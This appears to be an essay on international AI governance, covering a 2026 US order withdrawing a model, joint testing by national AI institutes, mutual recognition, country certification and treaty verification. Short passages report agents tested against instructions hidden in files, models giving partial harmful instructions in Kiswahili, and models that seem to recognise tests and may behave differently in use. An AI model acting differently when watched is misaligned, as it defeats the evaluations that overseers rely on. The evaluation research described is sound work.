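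Others concluded that dependence was a risk. Carney said it was never a good idea "to have one option" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would get a tool built on models from the French company Mistral, because France could not rely on the goodwill of partners able to cut it off. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* (Bergen and Nussbaum) also quotes French presidential candidates on the subject. Some of this was campaigning, and politicians who already wanted to subsidise local AI now had a strong argument for it. Still, a government that moves its civil service to a weaker model distrusts its partners enough to accept worse performance.

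### What would a country that relied on a US standard conclude?

Suppose Chile had let its hospitals buy any model the US government had tested. Fable 5 would have qualified on 9 June, but the hospitals would have lost it three days later because of a decision by the same government.

Chile could not have worked out what to do next, because the letter was secret and contained no details. If the flaw was serious, Chile should have warned its hospitals about Anthropic's other models, which stayed online. If the flaw was minor, it could have ignored the matter and waited.

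Chile would need a second supplier, and would have to pay for it every year, even if it expected an 18-day cut-off only once every ten years. Its hospitals would lose less than two days a year on average, but they would all lose the model on the same evening, and on 12 June nobody knew whether the ban would last 18 days or be permanent.

Chile could keep using American test methods. A published way to measure uplift is as good after 12 June as before, because Chilean scientists can check it themselves. But Chile should stop relying on American officials' judgement about who may have a model, at least until a law says on what grounds they can withdraw it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws a similar contrast between the EU's published rules on access to models and the classified American threshold.

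Having its own testers would not fully protect Chile either. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although similar American organisations had access (relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The EU's cybersecurity agency also lacked access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons. But if Britain's testers can't count on access, a new laboratory in Santiago would have a hard time getting any.

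The University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees with governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This is sensible, since the June order overrode the contracts. Washington could break a treaty too, but that would do more harm to its diplomatic relations.

### The criteria applied

Buchanan and Keohane's criteria apply to lasting institutions, and the June order was a single decision. Still, the order is the best available evidence of how the US government treats other countries when it controls a frontier model. A US standards body with its own law and an independent board could do better.

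| Criterion | US government in June 2026 | UN panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Not sought; the EU and several allies objected | Consensus on creating both bodies; the United States later voted against the panel's members |
| Respect for basic rights | No clear violation | No clear violation |
| Benefits unavailable elsewhere | Disputed, because the evidence is secret | Shared evidence and a forum for every state, but no control over any model |
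| Conduct that matches stated aims | Poor; ten days earlier the president had ruled out mandatory licensing | Good, within a narrow mandate |
| Information that outsiders can check | Almost none | Published reports and summaries |

The UN bodies do better on nearly every criterion, but mostly because they have so little power. They can easily be open and inoffensive because nobody has to obey them. A UN agency that could switch off Fable 5 would face the same pressure to keep a dangerous flaw secret, and China and the United States would both try to influence it.

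Much of what went wrong in June would be easy to fix. Commerce could have published its reasons a few weeks later, once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. It could have shown the evidence to Britain's testers in confidence, or given the company a hearing within days. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with clear emergency powers, and expects critics to say that industry would capture it. He replies that the present system is already open to capture, since one company's unverified claim led to a worldwide shutdown of another's product. Foreigners would still have no vote after these changes, but they would learn the reasons for decisions that affect them, which is the least they can fairly ask.

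### Countries outside the room

In its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI counted which countries had taken part in seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7's statement, the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 of the 193 UN members were party to none of them, and most of those were developing countries. Only the G7 members were party to all seven.

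The figure somewhat overstates how many people were left out, because it counts a small island state the same as Pakistan, and several of the largest developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, had joined at least one initiative. It also understates the problem, because it counts a country as included for signing a declaration, even if that country had no part in writing tests.

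Participation has widened since then, partly through the UN's two AI bodies. WAICO's founders include Pakistan, Ethiopia and Togo, which were in none of the seven initiatives. Kenya and South Africa backed the September call for mandatory testing, and Sierra Leone joined the Paris Declaration.

But the new places are mostly in bodies that discuss AI or promise training. Pre-release testing of frontier models is still concentrated in the United States and, when developers allow it, Britain. Some countries are responding by relying less on American models. RUSI points to Latam-GPT in Latin America and Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If enough countries do this, an American standard for closed models will cover less of the AI their people use.

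### What do people want?

Surveys of public trust put the United States in a poor starting position as a rule-setter. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports medians of 55 percent for people's own country, 53 percent for the EU, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

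The question was about effectiveness, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the EU has any right to make rules for Kenya. Many respondents probably knew little about AI law and were giving their general opinion of each power. Pew also asked more than a year before the June order, which is unlikely to have raised trust in the United States abroad.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that roughly three-quarters supported international laws on AI. These supporters may be picturing a treaty, a UN agency or their own country's rules applied everywhere, and they might change their minds if they learned who would have a vote.

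The two surveys are compatible, because people can want international rules and still trust their own government most to apply them. If they do, they would more readily accept a certificate their own officials had helped check than one from Washington or Geneva alone.

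## Can national testing be joined into an international system?

Laboratories in different countries need to get the same result from the same test before officials from those countries can endorse a single certificate. A network of government AI institutes has practised this since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*).

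The United States hosted the first meeting and helped lead the first joint test, but it did not take part in the third test, in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published joint test after that one (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

### What the joint tests found

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's initial test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the American one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how the institutes' software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

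A six-point gap could easily determine whether a model passes. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a limit of 92 percent, Singapore would have cleared a model that the other two would have stopped.

The results on a reading test differed for another reason. The United States scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, so their score was closer to the best the model could do. A model's best performance is the more useful measure for dangerous abilities because a determined attacker would also work on the instructions. Countries that want to accept each other's results therefore have to agree on how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model.

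Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

The third exercise was the largest and tested AI agents. In one part, two models attempted tasks involving fraud or private information in nine languages, while two other models and human annotators judged their behaviour. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved safely in 57 percent of tasks in English and 47 percent in Farsi. The smaller model behaved safely more often in French (35 percent) than in English (24 percent).

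Agents seemed better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files when the text was in Farsi, but apparently this was because they had trouble carrying out the instructions. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. A certificate for one version could therefore be a poor guide to the safety of the next, even if the developer didn't change the safeguards.

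The automated judges were also unreliable. Depending on the language, the better one disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they were usually too lenient. Kenya would have good reason to reject a certificate that relied on such a judge, even if the same test worked well in English.

Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada had no documented role in running models either, so national income does not fully explain which countries ran them. A country that has never run a test will find it harder to judge whether a partner ran it properly.

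### Testing before release, and Appia

The joint exercises used models that were already public. The United States and Britain have gone further by testing closed models together before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites their test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. This joint testing is the closest existing practice to what an international release rule would need, but it depends on the developer's consent, which Anthropic reportedly did not give Britain's institute for Mythos 5.1.

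The Appia Foundation is trying to make test results reusable between companies. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, the insurance firm Armilla AI and the testing company Nemko. Its public specifications will come in two layers, one that sets out requirements and one that helps assessors check them.

Suppose OpenAI shows that a model meets Appia's requirements for resisting hidden instructions. A German company that builds hospital software on the model could reuse that evidence, and its assessor would only have to check what the company had added. This could save a lot of work, but the evidence might no longer hold if the company retrained the model or gave it new tools. Governments would also have to decide whether to accept Appia's criteria. Appia's initial members don't include Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese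 company.

### Mutual recognition among allies

Rasser wants the American review agency he proposes to have a path toward mutual recognition with allies. OpenAI likewise imagines a network of national institutes that use shared methods and recognise each other's evidence. Such an arrangement could work in four steps:

1. The members agree on a test protocol, including how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities.
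2. Their laboratories all test the same public model without seeing each other's scores. A laboratory whose score is too far from the rest has to find out why, as Singapore did.
3. One approved laboratory tests each new model and issues a certificate for that version.
4. The other members accept the certificate unless they object within a fixed time and give reasons.

Electrical products already have an international testing system. The International Electrotechnical Commission organises reviews in which testing bodies check each other, and it bars countries from repeating tests. In a similar system for AI, the members should assign the laboratory, because developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient one.

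This design needs no new international authority, and each government keeps control of its own market. It also does the least for countries outside the group, which could read the certificates but not help write the protocol.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum rules and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter the labs.

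In the version they describe, a certified country would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations (a hundredth of the threshold in the three US state laws), for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

Members would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, along with other goods whose supply chains included AI from those countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to them. A stronger version would make these bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Governments usually need political will to punish a rule-breaker, but here they would need it to avoid punishing one. However, one large market could leave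 and set off a chain of departures.

The import ban has become harder to apply since 2023. So many companies now use AI to write software or design parts that customs officers could hardly trace it through every supply chain. A ban limited to AI models and services would be more practical, though it would put less pressure on countries outside the system.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the organisation and admit others later. The organisation could also monitor companies for countries without enough experts. This would help a state like Togo more than a certificate from a foreign laboratory would.

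### A US body that adds foreign members

Hassabis's standards body has no foreign seats, but its founders could add them. Foreign governments might first observe the tests, then vote on the acceptable level of risk, and finally help appoint the board. This sequence would let the United States start the body quickly and would give other countries a reason to accept its certificates.

The difficulty is getting the founder to share control once the body works. In 1998 the US Commerce Department arranged for a private organisation, ICANN, to manage the internet's system of names and addresses. The department planned to end its own oversight by 2000 but did not do so until 2016. The Basel Committee on banking admitted China, Brazil and India in 2009, almost 35 years after its founding.

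A founding law could set a deadline for giving foreign governments their first seats on the body, and let the body's certificates lapse abroad if Congress missed the deadline. The law would also have to specify which governments qualify, because if the United States chose them one by one, a government that criticised American policy might never get a seat.

### A treaty with inspection

Treaty proposals go beyond release rules and would control training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while keeping current, safe applications available. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a full draft agreement and acknowledges that there would be costs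 to industry and financial markets and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A, is a detailed story of how such a deal might work, written as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make labs more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

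Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of advanced chips and establish where existing chips are, then audit each other's data centres. Each side could slow down because it could see that the other had done the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Semafor that he and his co-authors are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people need to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

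The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real decision procedures. This gap is serious because the procedure would largely determine what the treaty does. If a large training run needed permission from both governments, either could hold up the other's companies indefinitely, but if both had to agree to stop a run, either could let its own companies race ahead. The treaty could refer disputes to a panel of scientists, but each government would then have to accept rulings against its own companies.

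Another objection is that researchers might discover a way to train very capable models on modest hardware, which data-centre inspections would miss. Plan A aims to slow such research, but it also calls for AI research to be public, which would spread the method quickly. One reader of the plan suggested restricting what researchers may publish. That might delay the spread, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous the models are.

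### Case one: a closed American model

Suppose an American company is about to release a closed model, and testers find that it helps novices with a dangerous biological procedure more than the agreed limit allows. Suppose also that each design in the table is fully in force and that the United States has joined it.

| | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can block release | If the company refuses the test |
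|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | One approved laboratory, probably American or British | The laboratory and the company; partners see the certificate and a summary | Each government, in its own market | It gets no certificate and loses the markets that require one |
| Certified countries | The US regulator or an assessor it approves | The US regulator; the international organisation only audits the regulator | The US regulator | It loses its licence and access to data centres |
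| US body with foreign members | The body's own staff | Staff and board members with security clearance | The board, in the United States and in countries that have adopted its rule | It loses those markets |
| Treaty | US inspectors, with Chinese inspectors checking their work | Both governments, with dangerous details removed | One government or both, depending on the voting rule | Washington must stop the company or break the treaty |

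Mutual recognition would give a foreign government the least control over a release in the United States. Norway could keep the model out of its market but could not prevent people elsewhere from misusing it. Under the other designs, Norway would depend on the US regulator, the board or the two treaty powers to block the release.

Certification has a different weakness if the US government itself refuses to join. Members could stop buying American AI, but their hospitals and companies would lose tools they use every day. A ban on chip exports would also be awkward, since American companies design most advanced chips. Members would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and probably South Korea on their side to put much pressure on Washington.

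### Case two: an open-weight Chinese model

Now suppose a Chinese company plans to publish the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability. In this case, China belongs to the treaty but not to the allied group or the US body, and it may or may not have a certificate.

| | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can block release | If the company refuses the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Any member's laboratory, once the weights are public | Everyone, if the laboratory publishes them | Only China | Members test the published model anyway |
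| Certified countries | China's regulator if China is certified; otherwise members, after publication | The regulator that ran the test | China's regulator | A certified China revokes the company's licence; members shut out an uncertified China's AI and stop selling it chips |
| US body with foreign members | The body, before release if the company applies and afterwards if not | The body, and the public if it chooses | Only China; the body can keep the model off American cloud services | It loses American business customers, but people can still download the model |
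| Treaty | Chinese inspectors, with American inspectors checking their work | Both governments | One government or both, before anyone publishes the weights | Beijing must stop the company or break the treaty |

Only the treaty, or certification with China as a member, would reliably stop the dangerous file before it spread. A group of allies could test the file only after it had spread, to warn hospitals and cloud companies and show what defences people need.

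Certification without China would still affect ordinary business. A Brazilian company that built its product on an uncertified model could lose its customers in every member country, so it might choose another model. If enough companies did this, the developer might agree to testing.

### Secret tests

Testers have to keep their best questions about biological weapons secret. Canada's institute therefore recommends that testers be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

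Two countries could check each other's tests without sharing the questions. Each would write a secret test to a common specification, and both would run their tests on the same model. Similar scores would give each country some confidence in the other's work, and a large difference would show that one test needed attention. The network did not try this in its first exercise, which used only public benchmarks, or in its third, where the fraud and privacy tasks came mostly from public sources.

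Some members could share more. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia already exchange intelligence, and their institutes could share test results through the same channels. Mutual recognition would then start with a fairly small group that excludes Japan, Kenya and the EU.

### Immature measurement

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first shared guidance in July 2026. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose an existing test, run it and find faults in it. It does not cover uplift trials, tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, or how to interpret results. A rule on dangerous models would need all of these.

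The network's own exercises suggest some remedies for institutes, such as registering their methods before a test, sharing code and logs, and comparing automated scores with human ones. In the first exercise, sharing code and logs cut the gap on the mathematics test from 6.5 points to 1.6. The network plans more guidance, particularly on agents. NIST's draft on measuring uplift would meet another need if other institutes adopted it.

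A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Some agents in the third exercise appeared to recognise that their surroundings were simulated. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools. Agreeing on a protocol would not be enough, because laboratories could all get the same score from a model that behaves differently once people use it.

### Looking inside data centres

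A release test requires access to a finished model, but a limit on training also requires a way to know what thousands of chips are doing. Inspectors can begin with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits in which inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start these visits immediately if they let the inspectors in.

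Finding out what the chips compute is harder. In one approach, a developer keeps records of a training run, and inspectors check them by repeating small parts of the run. Inspectors would need to do this without copying the model or the company's methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying compliance with AI rules in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort that includes building special hardware and installing it there.

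The work of joining national testing into an international system has barely begun. Plan A calls for declarations and new equipment covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track. He adds that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration and its promise not to use inspections for spying.

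Even counting 99 percent of chips might not be enough. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the uncounted 1 percent would be 200,000. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the US state laws, in about two weeks. It would be hard for a secret project to gather those chips in one place and power them without anyone noticing. But to look for such a project, inspectors would need other sources of information, such as satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers.

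Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends developing verification technology faster, so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements. The United States could pay for this research without committing to a treaty. Britain or Japan could also let inspectors try the methods in their data centres, where a leak would matter less than in an American lab.

### American reluctance and Chinese participation

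Mutual recognition is the easiest of the four designs to reconcile with the Trump administration's views, because it gives no foreign body authority over American companies. The United States also still contributes to shared methods. The network's guidance builds on a NIST document, and the cybersecurity part of the third exercise used a version of a test that CAISI created, although the US government did not take part. The United States would still need to issue a certificate for others to recognise, which Rasser's agency or one of the bills in Congress could make possible.

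The treaty would require the most from Washington, which would have to let Chinese inspectors check American data centres. Few governments would agree to that before a serious accident. The planned US-Chinese contact line for AI incidents could give the two sides some practice in exchanging warnings, but it does not include inspections.

Jointly testing open-weight models would be an easier way to start cooperating with China. A Chinese laboratory and Singapore's institute could both test Qwen and Llama, then compare their scores and look for the causes of any differences. None of the network's three exercises included a Chinese institute.

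China would need a stronger reason to accept outside checks on its regulator. Trager and colleagues propose access to foreign markets and chips as an incentive. But they expect certification to be necessary for chip exports and probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for political reasons. China could adopt every required rule and still not get the chips, so the United States would have to decide whether to sell them to a rival that complied.
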